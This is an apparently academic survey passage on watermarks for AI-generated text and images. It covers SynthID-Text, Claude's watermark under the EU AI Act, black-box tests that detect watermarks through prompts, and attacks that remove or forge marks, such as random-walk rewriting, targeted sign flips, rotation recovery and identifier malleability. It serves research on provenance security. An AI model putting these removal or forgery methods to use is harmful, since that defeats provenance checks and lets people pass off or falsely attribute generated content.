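The balance depends on having exactly two competitors in each match. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and each match has three competitors. If the words have equal bits, the likelier word wins 70% of the time. If only the likelier word has a 1, it wins unless all three competitors are the other word, so it wins 97.3% of the time. If only the other word has a 1, the likelier word wins only when it fills all three places, which happens 34.3% of the time. The average over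 the four combinations of bits is 67.9%, so the sampler picks the likelier word less often than the model's 70%. Dathathri and colleagues offer this setting to providers who want a stronger signal and will accept some loss of quality. Gemini uses two competitors, and *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) describes two competitors and 20 to 30 layers as the typical configuration.

### Reading the score

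The detector recomputes the bits of each token in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about ½. In marked text, the token that wins a layer has a bit of 1 for that layer with probability (3 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two draws from the distribution entering the layer give the same token. In the weather example, C starts at 0.38, so the first layer's bit is 1 about 65.5% of the time. As the probability of one word approaches 1, so does C, and the chance that the bit is 1 falls to ½.

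This limits how many layers are useful. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, prove that detection with the plain average improves up to a certain number of layers and then gets worse, because the later layers contribute only noise. Detection with a Bayesian score, which is trained on examples to estimate how much evidence each layer provides, levels off instead. They also prove that fair bits give better detection than biased ones. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) shows that the signal must shrink from layer to layer in every existing distortion-free watermark built from layers. It proposes making each layer weaker so that the randomness lasts longer.

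Omidi and colleagues report that in the *Nature* experiments, the Bayesian score caught 85% of marked 400-token answers from Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, when the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. The best competing method caught 73%. *TextSeal* (2026) objects that the Bayesian score depends on the texts used for training, and that it isn't a p-value and so doesn't by itself bound the rate of false accusations. The plain average does allow such a bound, because the bits of unrelated text behave like coin flips. Dathathri and colleagues set their thresholds by measuring scores on human-written answers.

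### What the *Nature* paper proves

Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several levels of distribution preservation, the weakest of which covers only a single token. The two-competitor tournament has this property, by the averaging argument above, but that doesn't guarantee that the distribution of a whole response is preserved. If the same four tokens occur twice in an essay, the seed repeats and the tournament favours the same next word both times, which can trap the model in a loop.

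The remedy is "repeated context masking". The sampler keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used for marking. When one recurs, it picks the next token with ordinary randomness and leaves it unmarked. A parameter K sets how many responses the list covers, including the current one. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that masking over K responses preserves the joint distribution of K responses.

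Dathathri and colleagues used K = 1 in most of their experiments. They call the configuration that preserves a single response "non-distortionary SynthID-Text" and report that Google put it into Gemini. In the terms used for the other schemes, it has single-output preservation. The sampler clears its list after each response, so repeating a prompt reuses the same bits, much as with Aaronson's rule, which gave 20 identical answers. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes responses less varied. The effect may not require a repeated prompt, because chat systems usually put the same formatting tokens before every answer, and in the published algorithm the context for the first word includes the end of the prompt. The first words of unrelated answers could therefore share a seed.

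A provider could achieve full undetectability by never clearing the list. The sampler would then never use a seed twice, so the hybrid argument for the scheme of Christ and colleagues would apply here too. But all the provider's servers would have to share one growing list, and common phrases would soon stop carrying the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues say that a larger K lowers detectability and requires more computation.

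### Twenty million responses

To test whether users noticed the watermark, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. These are a single result, because both rates are shares of all the ratings received and one must rise by as much as the other falls. The two figures probably differ because of rounding.

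The size of effect the test could have missed depends on the number of responses users rated, which Dathathri and colleagues do not state. The table assumes that 80% of ratings were positive and gives the difference the experiment would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting at the 5% significance level.

| Share of responses with a rating | Ratings per group | Detectable difference in thumbs-up rate |
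|---|---|---|
| All | 10 million | 0.05 percentage points |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.6 percentage points |

Even the last row would rule out a large loss of quality. But users rated answers one at a time, and a watermark can make many answers resemble each other without making any of them worse. The experiment therefore tested the property the theorem already covers and provided little information about correlations between responses.

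In a smaller study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions that called for an explanation. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. If each question produced one judgment and there were no ties, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 52.6% to 47.4%. If half the judgments were ties, the same chance of detection would have required a preference of about 53.6% to 46.4% among the rest.

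The watermark also slows generation very little. In Google's measurements, a 30-layer watermark raised the time per token for Gemma 7B from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. Many commercial systems speed up generation by having a small model propose several tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Dathathri and colleagues adapted the watermark to this method in two ways, one that keeps the full signal but may reduce the speedup and another that preserves the speedup but may weaken the signal.

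### Claude's watermark

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes the mark as a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, and otherwise relies on Google's two studies. The announcement does not give the number of tournament competitors, the context length or the number of responses covered by masking, and these settings determine which of the *Nature* theorems applies.

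Anthropic claims that a reader cannot distinguish a watermarked response from an unwatermarked one. This claim is much weaker than cryptographic undetectability, because a reader judges a few responses by eye. It can be true even if a statistical test on thousands of responses detects the watermark every time.

Anthropic's example is a sentence that could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". 404 Media objected that this treats the two words as interchangeable, which a careful writer would not do. The objection applies equally to unwatermarked chatbots, because they also choose between such words at random, and a distribution-preserving mark does not change each word's overall probability. Anthropic's description of the mark as a "nudge" may have added to the confusion. For a given key and context, the tournament does make particular words more likely, and these changes cancel out only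 on average.

The watermark is weak where Claude has few choices. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. Short passages, code and proofread text carry little of the watermark for the same reason, but a translation carries it throughout because Claude chooses every word. A positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

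Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarked models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Text from six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k, which sharpen, flatten or cut off the model's probabilities before sampling. According to Dathathri and colleagues, SynthID-Text itself works with any setting that leaves some randomness, so the restriction probably comes from how Anthropic added the mark to those models.

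Anthropic offers detection in private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people therefore cannot test a text for the mark.

### The European duty to mark

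Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has required providers to mark generated content since 2 August 2026. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, and the marks must be detectable, according to United Nations University. Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* that providers had until 2 December to bring older models into line, and that OpenAI's watermarking focused on images and audio. Anthropic is one of about 190 signatories to a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet the duty.

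Article 50(2) requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible, but it does not require proof that outsiders cannot notice the mark. Anthropic's account of its commitments under the Code covers marking and access to detection, and does not mention such a proof. Providers now announce their watermarks, so they also have little reason to hide that a model has one. Undetectability still matters as a guarantee of quality, and because a pattern that outsiders can measure may help them remove or imitate the mark.

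Documentation has been a problem even for businesses that depend on these marks. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, the owner of a small game company asked whether text from the Gemini API was marked. The first respondent said it was not, but later checked with the team and confirmed that it was. According to another reply, no public tool could check text from Google's hosted models. One developer in the thread read the European Commission's guidelines as requiring both marking and a way to detect it.

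### Finding a watermark with prompts alone

Several research groups have run a version of the distinguisher's game on text watermarks. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, by Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich, describes three tests that use only prompts and answers. One counts how many different answers a prompt produces, which exposes schemes that reuse a stored list of random numbers. With a list of 256 entries, 1,000 long answers would include only about 251 distinct ones. Another test looks for context masking by comparing answers before and after the system clears its list of past contexts.

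The third test looks for a bias that depends on the last few tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues prompted the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought", followed by a repeated digit, with a random fruit from a list of four. They used ten openings and nine digits, and collected 100 answers for each combination. An ordinary model may prefer mangoes, but the preference should not depend strongly on the digit. In a watermarked model the digit changes the seed, so mangoes may become more likely after one digit and less likely after another, whatever the opening. The researchers then shuffled the results to see how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. They put the cost of this test at under $3 at OpenAI's late-2024 prices, and the cost of each of the other two at under 30 cents.

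In the main experiments, on Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, each test gave a median p-value below 0.05 only when the model carried the kind of watermark the test was designed to detect. The third test, applied to SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, gave a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. This result is consistent with the theorem in *Nature*, which covers a single response, because the test compares thousands of responses under one key.

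Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, explain that masking did not prevent this because, with K = 1, the list starts empty for each response, so the same bias applies in every query. The tester does need the right context length. If the watermark uses four tokens of context and the model writes the digit five times, the same four-digit context occurs twice, and masking turns off the watermark when the model chooses the fruit. A tester can estimate the length with further queries or start from the published default. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends a window of five tokens, made up of four context tokens and the one being chosen.

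Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, developed a single procedure for detecting many watermarking schemes. They tell the model to write a fixed string such as "abcd" and then answer a question, for example by naming a populous country. Changing the string changes the seed. They measure how this shifts the answers, repeat the measurement with a similar question, and compare the two shifts. Without a watermark, the shifts are unrelated, so their similarity is close to 0.

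| Watermark | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OPT-2.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| DiPmark | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Aaronson | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

DiPmark and Aaronson's rule were easier to detect than the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, even though they preserve the model's probabilities on average over keys and that scheme distorts them. Under one key and one context, Aaronson's rule always picks the same token, which is a larger shift than the Kirchenbauer scheme's mild preference for part of the vocabulary. This version of the test did not detect the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, because its random numbers don't depend on the context. For such schemes, Liu and colleagues ask the model to begin with a few random words, then group the answers that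 begin alike, since these mostly come from the same place in the stored list of random numbers.

Results on commercial systems are sparse and old. Gloaguen and colleagues found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, with p-values between 0.135 and 0.998. They also found none in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which is consistent with Google's statement at the time that it watermarked text only in the Gemini app and website. They did not test the website because that required entering prompts by hand. All these tests predate Claude's watermark and the 2026 confirmation that text from Gemini's API is watermarked. The tests also apply only to models, so they do not show whether a particular text, such as a student's essay, carries a watermark.

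Liu and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several keys for each response to hide the mark better, since the biases of different keys partly cancel. The detector must then try every key and take the highest score, which makes the mark somewhat harder for it to detect. But a few keys are not enough to hide the mark. When Gloaguen and colleagues used three keys with the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, their test still found the mark on all three models they tried, with median p-values below 0.0001.

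## Removing the mark

Suppose a code builds each codeword from a random 128-bit string r followed by the 128-bit value F(k, r), where F is a PRF. This is Rosulek's encryption scheme applied to a message of all zeros, so the same proof shows that no efficient observer can tell the codewords from random bits. The detector recomputes F from the first half and checks that it equals the second half. If an editor changes a single bit of r, the PRF returns an unrelated value and the check fails, except with probability 2^(−128). In an image generator, inversion alone would destroy the mark. At the 7.4% sign error rate that Wang and colleagues measured on unedited images, all 256 bits would come through intact about three times in a billion.

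This mark is undetectable and has no robustness at all, so a claim that a mark survives editing needs its own proof or experiment.

### A walk among acceptable answers

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) put no limit on how much an attacker may change the output. They call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without significantly lowering the output's quality. They prove that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even if the detection key is kept secret.

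Removal is defined here using a quality function Q, which scores each answer to a prompt from 0 to 1. Given a marked answer, the attacker succeeds by finding any answer that scores at least as well and that the detector does not flag. The two answers need not mean the same thing. For example, a student who wants to hide where an essay came from only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

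The attacker uses a "quality oracle", which computes Q, and a "perturbation oracle", which makes small random changes that preserve quality with at least some fixed probability. The attacker changes the answer repeatedly and undoes every change that takes the score below its starting value, which produces a random walk among acceptable answers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the walk can get from any acceptable answer to any other and does not settle into a fixed cycle. After enough steps, the current answer is then almost independent of the first one. The key played no part in choosing it, so by soundness the detector flags it no more often than its false-alarm rate ε.

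In the simpler version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, that is 45%. The one half appears because the theorem assumes that the walk works only if it starts from an answer of at least median quality. The general version, which *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates, allows any percentile in place of the median. As the percentile falls, the attacker's chance of success approaches 1 − ε.

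Zhang and colleagues tested the walk on 200-token news stories written by Llama 2 7B. A weaker model, T5-XL, replaced short stretches of text, and a reward model trained on human preferences did most of the quality checking. GPT-4 then compared the texts before and after the walk. The detection scores below are in standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

| Watermark | Score before | Score after | GPT-4 preference |
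|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

Each comparison scores +1 if GPT-4 strongly prefers the rewritten text, −1 if it strongly prefers the original and 0 otherwise. An average of −0.088 means that strong preferences for the original outnumbered those for the rewrite by about nine per hundred comparisons. These averages cover only texts on which the attack succeeded. When T5, the attacker's model, wrote whole stories, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. T5 could therefore remove the mark from stories it was too weak to write itself.

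Zhang and colleagues ran the walk only until the average p-value rose above 0.05, which was before the marks had disappeared. Fully mixed text would score 0 on average. A provider with ten rewritten texts from the same account, each scoring 1.63, could combine them into a score of about 5.1 if the scores are independent. The experiment is good evidence that a single text can escape detection, but it does not confirm the complete mixing that the theorem assumes.

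Zhang and colleagues also attacked two image watermarks, repainting small squares of each picture 100 times. Average p-values rose from below 0.00002 to 0.206 for Invisible Watermark, a classic scheme supplied with Stable Diffusion, and to 0.059 for Stable Signature, which builds the mark into the image decoder. They call these results preliminary because the repainting model was only somewhat weaker than the models that made the pictures.

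### Do the assumptions hold?

Zhang and colleagues defend the quality oracle by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing it. The watermarked model can itself grade the attacker's candidates. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that this fails for code, because whether a program does what a prompt asks is a non-trivial property of its behaviour, which no algorithm can decide for every program. But an attacker needs to check only one program, and a good set of tests may be enough. Some edits, such as renaming variables, preserve behaviour by construction and need no checking. The obfuscation that the paper studies for removing code watermarks relies on such edits.

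The perturbation oracle is harder to justify. The walk fails on prompts with only one good answer, but such answers cannot carry a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues infer that the walk is probably possible wherever watermarking is. This does not quite follow, because a watermark needs many good answers, whereas the walk also needs small steps between them that preserve quality. For example, a theorem may have several good proofs, but a text halfway between two of them is usually not a valid proof.

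The number of changes the attacker needs is proportional to the mixing time, which is how long the walk takes to lose its connection with the starting point. A walk that can reach every answer will eventually mix, but it may take a long time. An attacker who replaces one random word at a time would need about 1,200 accepted changes just to touch every word of a 200-word text. If the good answers form clusters with few links between them, the walk could take far longer than any attacker can wait. The theorem takes the mixing time as given, and the experiments do not measure it.

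Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help attackers more than defenders. In a thought experiment, a user asks for an essay whose text meets an arbitrary numerical condition, strict enough that only about one good essay qualifies. This leaves the model no freedom to hide a mark. They noted that models in November 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions. A model that can run code can evaluate them, but finding the qualifying essay may still take as many attempts as there are good essays, unless the condition has structure the model can exploit.

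This attack is consistent with the robustness theorems for pseudorandom codes, which hold only when the editor's changes are limited. The walk has no such limit and can end far from the original text. Zhang and colleagues call marks with bounded robustness "weak" and leave them out of the study, though they say such marks may well resist removal within their bounds. Weak marks can still be used to keep generated text out of training data, trace an exact passage and make cheating less convenient.

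### The limit at half the bits

Francati and colleagues calculate an upper limit on bounded robustness without using oracles or hardness assumptions. If an editor replaces every bit of a marked string with a fresh coin flip, only about half the bits change, because the rest match by chance. The result is a uniformly random string independent of the key, so a sound detector must almost never flag it. With an alphabet of q symbols, replacing every symbol at random changes about 1 − 1/q of the string. No sound detector can therefore withstand every edit that changes slightly more than this share.

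The limit applies to guarantees against all edits of a given size, but some larger edits do less damage. For example, a detector could easily recognise a watermarked string with every bit flipped. Relaxing soundness does not help much. If the detector may flag a fraction c of random strings, it still misses a fraction of about 1 − c of the strings that the editor has randomised.

Below the limit, a simple code works. The secret key is the codeword, and the detector accepts any string close enough to it. This code is not undetectable, because it repeats the same codeword every time. Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes are undetectable and also tolerate random errors at any rate below one half, so undetectability does not lower the maximum error rate in this setting. For text with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is 99.999% of the tokens, which is hardly a constraint. The limit of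 one half that Mazor and colleagues proved for text with one bit of entropy per token matters much more.

Francati and colleagues then looked for an ordinary edit that would bring the image watermark of Gunn and colleagues to the limit. Cropping 15 pixels from each side of a 512-pixel picture and enlarging it back to full size was enough. Sign errors were close to 50% in more than a thousand tests, and the decoder failed every time, though the pictures looked almost the same. Of the other edits they tried, only shrinking the picture and adding a black border did as much damage, and the border made the change obvious:

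| Edit | Does the content move? | Sign errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crop and enlarge | Yes | About 50% |
| Shrink and add a black border | Yes | About 50% |
| WebP at low quality | No | 34% |
| JPEG at 15% quality | No | 32% |
| Crop and add a black border | No | 16.7% |
| Shrink to 312 pixels and enlarge | No | 12.1% |

Francati and colleagues attribute the effect to resampling the whole picture, and acknowledge that cropping is not the independent random damage in their theorem. The table suggests that misalignment is the main cause. Each position in the latent covers an 8-by-8-pixel square. Cropping 15 pixels and enlarging moves about 93% of these squares by at least half their width. A 10-pixel crop moves 84% that far, and a 5-pixel crop only 36%, which would explain why 10 pixels were sometimes enough and 5 were unreliable.

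If misalignment causes the errors, much of the mark is still in the picture, whereas nothing can recover a mark from bits that an editor has truly randomised. A detector could shrink the image back to the size of the crop and add a border, which should bring the error rate down towards the 17% measured for cropping with a border. Gunn and colleagues' decoder worked at twice that rate. Because the size of the crop is unknown, the detector would have to try many sizes, which takes more computation and raises the chance of a false alarm.

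### A hidden mark with an exposed boundary

An attacker who chooses which values to change can make much smaller changes than one who adds random noise. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the pseudorandom-code watermark. Marked latents look like ordinary ones, but anyone who has read the design knows that the detector uses only the signs of the values, and so knows which changes affect detection. Flipping the sign of 0.1 changes the value by 0.2, while flipping the sign of 1.9 changes it by 3.8. An attacker can therefore flip the signs of the values closest to zero and leave the rest alone. This requires no key and almost no computing, unlike the noise-recovery attack of Wang and colleagues.

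The flipped values still follow the bell curve, so the generator produces an ordinary picture. Moving each value just past zero would be a smaller change, but the values would no longer follow the bell curve, which would spoil the image.

Lee and colleagues measure a change by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A typical latent of 16,384 values has length 128. They report that targeted sign flips need up to 15 times less change than random noise, and give lengths of 3 and 45 for flipping 5% of the signs as an example. Their results table implies lengths of about 2 and 20, a factor of 10. When the attacker flips a small share p of the signs, the factor is roughly 2.2/√p, so it reaches 15 when p is about 2%.

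They also tested whole images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, with an attacker who did not know the prompt and could invert only approximately:

| Length of added change | Removed by random noise | Removed by targeted flips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 | 3% | 31% |
| 12 | 14% | 43% |

Targeting helps, but most images kept their marks even at length 12, where they had begun to differ visibly from the originals. The figures may also overstate removal. Lee and colleagues designated one message as the mark and counted an image as unmarked if that message was unreadable, but Gunn and colleagues' separate test for the presence of a mark tolerates more errors than their message decoder.

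As a defence, Lee and colleagues propose that the provider multiply every marked latent by one secret random rotation before generating the image. The detector reverses the rotation before reading the signs. A rotated Gaussian is still Gaussian, so the mark stays undetectable. An attacker who does not know the rotation cannot tell which changes will flip signs, because reversing the rotation keeps the length of any change but makes its direction random.

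An efficient attacker who has only marked samples is provably not noticeably better at removing the mark than random noise of the same length, as long as the detector is "well-behaved", meaning that it accepts everything within some distance of a codeword. The condition is needed because a badly designed detector could reject any latent whose deviation from the nearest codeword looks like the sum of two other codewords. An attacker could then remove a mark by adding a tiny multiple of the sum of two other marked latents. The rotation would not prevent this, because it turns all the latents in the same way.

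The rotation takes about 1.07 gigabytes to store and adds 1.1 seconds per image, or about 8.5% of the generation time. Lee and colleagues suspected that an attacker who could also see the detector's results on noisy images might learn the rotation, but they left the question open.

### Removal as a security game

Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, answer it with an attack and a new scheme. They define four games, two for detecting marks and two for removing them:

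| Game | What the attacker gets | Goal | Scheme they credit with security |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND0 | One latent | Tell whether it is marked | Gaussian Shading with reused nonces |
| IND1 | Many marked and ordinary latents, then one more | Tell whether the last one is marked | Pseudorandom code, Gaussian Shading++ |
| REM1 | Many marked and ordinary latents, then a marked target | Remove the mark with a change of limited length | Secret rotation |
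| REM2 | The same, plus the detector's answers to one batch of queries sent before the target arrives | Remove the mark with a change of limited length | The new scheme |

IND0 is a computational version of single-output preservation. IND1 corresponds to undetectability, although its attacker receives random samples and does not choose messages.

Enough noise destroys any mark, so the removal games compare the attacker with an opponent that adds random noise. For a constant c of at least 1, a scheme is c-REM1-secure or c-REM2-secure if, for every efficient attacker and every length σ,

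Pr[attacker succeeds with length σ] − Pr[random noise succeeds with length cσ] is at most negligible.

IND-CPA security doesn't guarantee that the mark is hard to remove. A scheme can be IND-CPA secure even if a little random noise is enough to erase its mark.

Lee and Chang compare the step from REM1 to REM2 with the step from IND-CPA to IND-CCA1 security in encryption. An IND-CPA attacker can only have messages encrypted, while an IND-CCA1 attacker can also have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted before it receives the challenge. Some IND-CPA-secure schemes are not IND-CCA1-secure. Access to a detector reveals information about its key, much as access to decryption does. The parallel is inexact because an IND-CCA1 attacker can choose each query after seeing the previous answers, whereas a REM2 attacker must send all its queries at once.

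### What a batch of queries reveals

The secret rotation fails in REM2, where Lee and Chang recovered a close approximation of it using d² queries for a latent of d values. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, where d = 16,384, this is about 270 million queries. They argue that any efficient attack of this kind needs on the order of d² queries, up to logarithmic factors. Their own full-size test took about 23 hours on five GPUs, although they at one point call that number of queries prohibitive.

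Lee and Chang measured success by the alignment between recovered and true axes, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.008. At full size, the average alignment was 0.987 for a detector that tolerates 1% sign errors, 0.915 for 10% and 0.871 for 30%. An alignment of 0.871 means a recovered axis is about 29 degrees off, which would make it harder to identify the values closest to zero. They do not report how many marks an attacker could remove with the recovered rotation.

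An attack on a commercial service would also be much slower. In the test, each GPU handled about 650 queries a second, too many to generate and invert an image for each one, so the detector must have received latents directly. If inverting an image takes 2.5 seconds, about as long as generating one, the provider would need 21 GPU-years to answer 270 million queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, an attacker with 1,000 accounts would need about nine months. But the provider uses the same rotation for every image, so an attacker who learns it can use it on all of them.

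### A fresh rotation for every image

The new scheme keeps the long-term rotation and adds a second one that changes with every image. As in Gaussian Shading++, the first half of the latent carries an encoded random nonce, which determines the signs of the second half. Here the nonce also determines a one-time rotation of the second half. The long-term rotation then mixes the two halves. To detect the mark, the provider reverses the long-term rotation, reads the nonce, reverses the one-time rotation and checks the remaining signs. Lee and Chang liken this to hybrid encryption, in which a long-term key protects a fresh key for each message.

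The detector must also tolerate more errors in the first half than in the second. The second half then fails first as an attacker adds noise, so the detector's answers reveal information only about a rotation that the provider will never use again. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Lee and Chang estimate tolerances of 31% for the first half and 26% for a second half that carries a message. By a normal approximation, the chance that random noise makes the first half fail while the second survives is less than one in a trillion per query.

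The scheme is provably √2-REM2-secure, meaning that no efficient attacker does noticeably better than random noise that is √2 times as long. The proof first treats all pseudorandom components as truly random, then replaces them one by one in a hybrid argument. The factor √2 allows for an attacker who learns which directions belong to each half but not how the axes lie within it. Because destroying either half removes the mark, such an attacker can put its whole change into one half, where it has the same effect as a change √2 times as long spread over both.

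Suppose a detector tolerates 26% wrong signs and inversion is perfect. Random noise must then have a length of about 136 to remove the mark. If the signs are exposed, a targeted attack needs a length of only about 25. Against the new scheme, an attack concentrated on the second half still needs about 96, three-quarters of the length of the latent itself.

In tests, the attack that had recovered the old rotation reached an alignment of at most 0.01 against the new scheme. Targeted flips removed about as many marks as noise did. At length 30, both removed 8% of marks that carried no message, while for marks with a 512-bit message, targeted flips removed 19% and noise removed 17%. The FID was 63.80 with the watermark and 63.46 without it, a difference close to the standard deviation of about 0.3.

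The theorem assumes a secure pseudorandom code, but the tests used Gunn and colleagues' implementation, whose published parameters are easy to attack, so the proof gives no guarantee at those parameters. Those attacks read the codeword from the signs of the latent, which the long-term rotation hides, so they would not work without changes.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker gets only one batch of queries. Lee and Chang call the game with adaptive queries REM3 and expect the scheme to fail it. An attacker could learn the one-time rotation of a single image, use it to work out which directions belong to the first half, and then probe those directions alone. The attack again takes on the order of d² queries. Lee and Chang suggest that providers can make such attacks harder with rate limits, slow responses and checks for suspicious queries, because adaptive attacks must proceed in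 sequence. But the attack they outline seems to need only two large batches, and an attacker could spread each batch over many accounts.

In REM2, the attacker's queries also end before the target arrives. But someone with a working detector can test edited versions of the image they want to clean and keep the mildest edit that evades detection. Encryption theory has a separate game, IND-CCA2, for attackers who can keep making queries after receiving the challenge. Lee and Chang's theorem has no counterpart for removal.

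### What distance in the latent leaves out

All these removal theorems limit the length of the change to the latent, but a person removing a mark cares how the picture looks. Cropping 15 pixels from each side is barely visible, yet it scrambles about half the signs, far more than a detector could be expected to handle. Lee and Chang tested JPEG compression and added noise, and the detector found at least 91% of the marks at every setting, but they did not test cropping.

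Regeneration also changes the latent a lot and the picture only a little. The attacker adds noise to a compressed version of the image and has a diffusion model remove it, which produces a similar picture with different fine detail. The new scheme's marks survived this attack at all three strengths Lee and Chang tried. That result is purely experimental, since their theorem doesn't cover attackers who exploit the inversion process. The theorem also doesn't cover the walk of Zhang and colleagues, which repaints a picture piece by piece and can move the latent any distance.

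Text has no latent, so robustness theorems for text watermarks are stated in terms of the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. A paraphrase can replace most of the tokens in an essay and keep the argument intact. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2023 that paraphrasing had mixed success against marks designed to survive editing, because it often left some phrases unchanged or made the text worse. Language models have become much better at rewriting since then. An attacker with an unmarked model as good as the provider's can have it rewrite the whole essay, without keeping to the theorems' limits on edited tokens.

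## Forged marks and false attribution

Some attackers want to forge a watermark rather than remove one. A forged mark can make a real photograph appear AI-generated, attribute text to a provider whose model never wrote it, or attribute one user's images to another. Undetectability prevents none of these attacks. Even when no one without the key can detect a mark, an outsider may still be able to change the identifier inside it.

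### Changing an identifier without the key

Gaussian Shading hides a user's identifier with a stream cipher, which XORs the message with a keystream. Flipping one bit of the ciphertext therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted message, a property that cryptographers call malleability. Suppose a provider has given the identifier 0110 to Mallory and 0011 to Alice. The two differ in the second and fourth bits, so Mallory flips those bits of the ciphertext in her own image:

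| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Mallory's identifier | 0110 |
| Keystream | 1011 |
| Ciphertext in her image | 1101 |
| Ciphertext with bits 2 and 4 flipped | 1000 |
| After XOR with the keystream | 0011 |

The provider now reads Alice's identifier. Mallory had to know how the two identifiers differ, but she never learned the key.

Real schemes repeat the identifier so that a majority vote can correct errors. With three copies, changing one achieves nothing, but changing two is enough:

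| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallory's identifier | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| Keystream | 1011 | 0010 | 1100 | |
| Ciphertext | 1101 | 0100 | 1010 | |
| Decrypted after changing copy 1 | 0011 | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| Decrypted after changing copies 1 and 2 | 0011 | 0011 | 0110 | 0011 |

Repeating the identifier raises the number of flips Mallory needs from two to four. It also helps her, because the vote corrects her mistakes as readily as it corrects compression damage. The third copy still contains her own identifier, but the other two outvote it.

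In Gaussian Shading++, half the latent carries 32 encrypted copies of a 256-bit identifier, so changing one bit of the identifier takes 17 sign flips. Two random identifiers differ in about 128 bits, so switching one to the other takes about 2,200 flips among the latent's 16,384 signs. The scheme's IND$-CPA proof remains valid because the attacker in that game never submits a ciphertext for decryption. In the original Gaussian Shading, a provider can defeat the switch by recording which user received each nonce and relying on those records instead of the identifier in the image.

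Encryption designers normally prevent malleability with an authentication tag, a value computed from the message and a secret key that stops matching if anyone changes the message. A tag on the identifier would prevent Mallory's switch. But because the tag authenticates only the identifier and not what the picture shows, she could still copy the entire ciphertext, tag included, from one of Alice's images into a new picture.

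### Soundness and unforgeability

The fragile code discussed under removal, a random string r followed by F(k, r), is sound and undetectable, but anyone who recovers one codeword can reuse it in other content.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* points out that the adversary in the soundness definition has seen no marked output and cannot test anything on the detector, while the adversary in robustness definitions can often do both. Soundness therefore doesn't rule out forgery. It suits a provider that wants to keep its own text out of its training data and can tolerate discarding a few human essays, but it is too weak to support an accusation. It also doesn't protect honest people who read a chatbot's answer and rewrite it thoroughly, because their text is no longer independent of the key.

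In the unforgeability game, the adversary receives as many marked outputs as it can request. It also gets access to the detector or, if detection is public, the verification key. It wins if it produces content that the detector accepts but that is far from every output it received. The definition therefore needs a measure of distance, and choosing one is much of the difficulty.

### Copying marks between images

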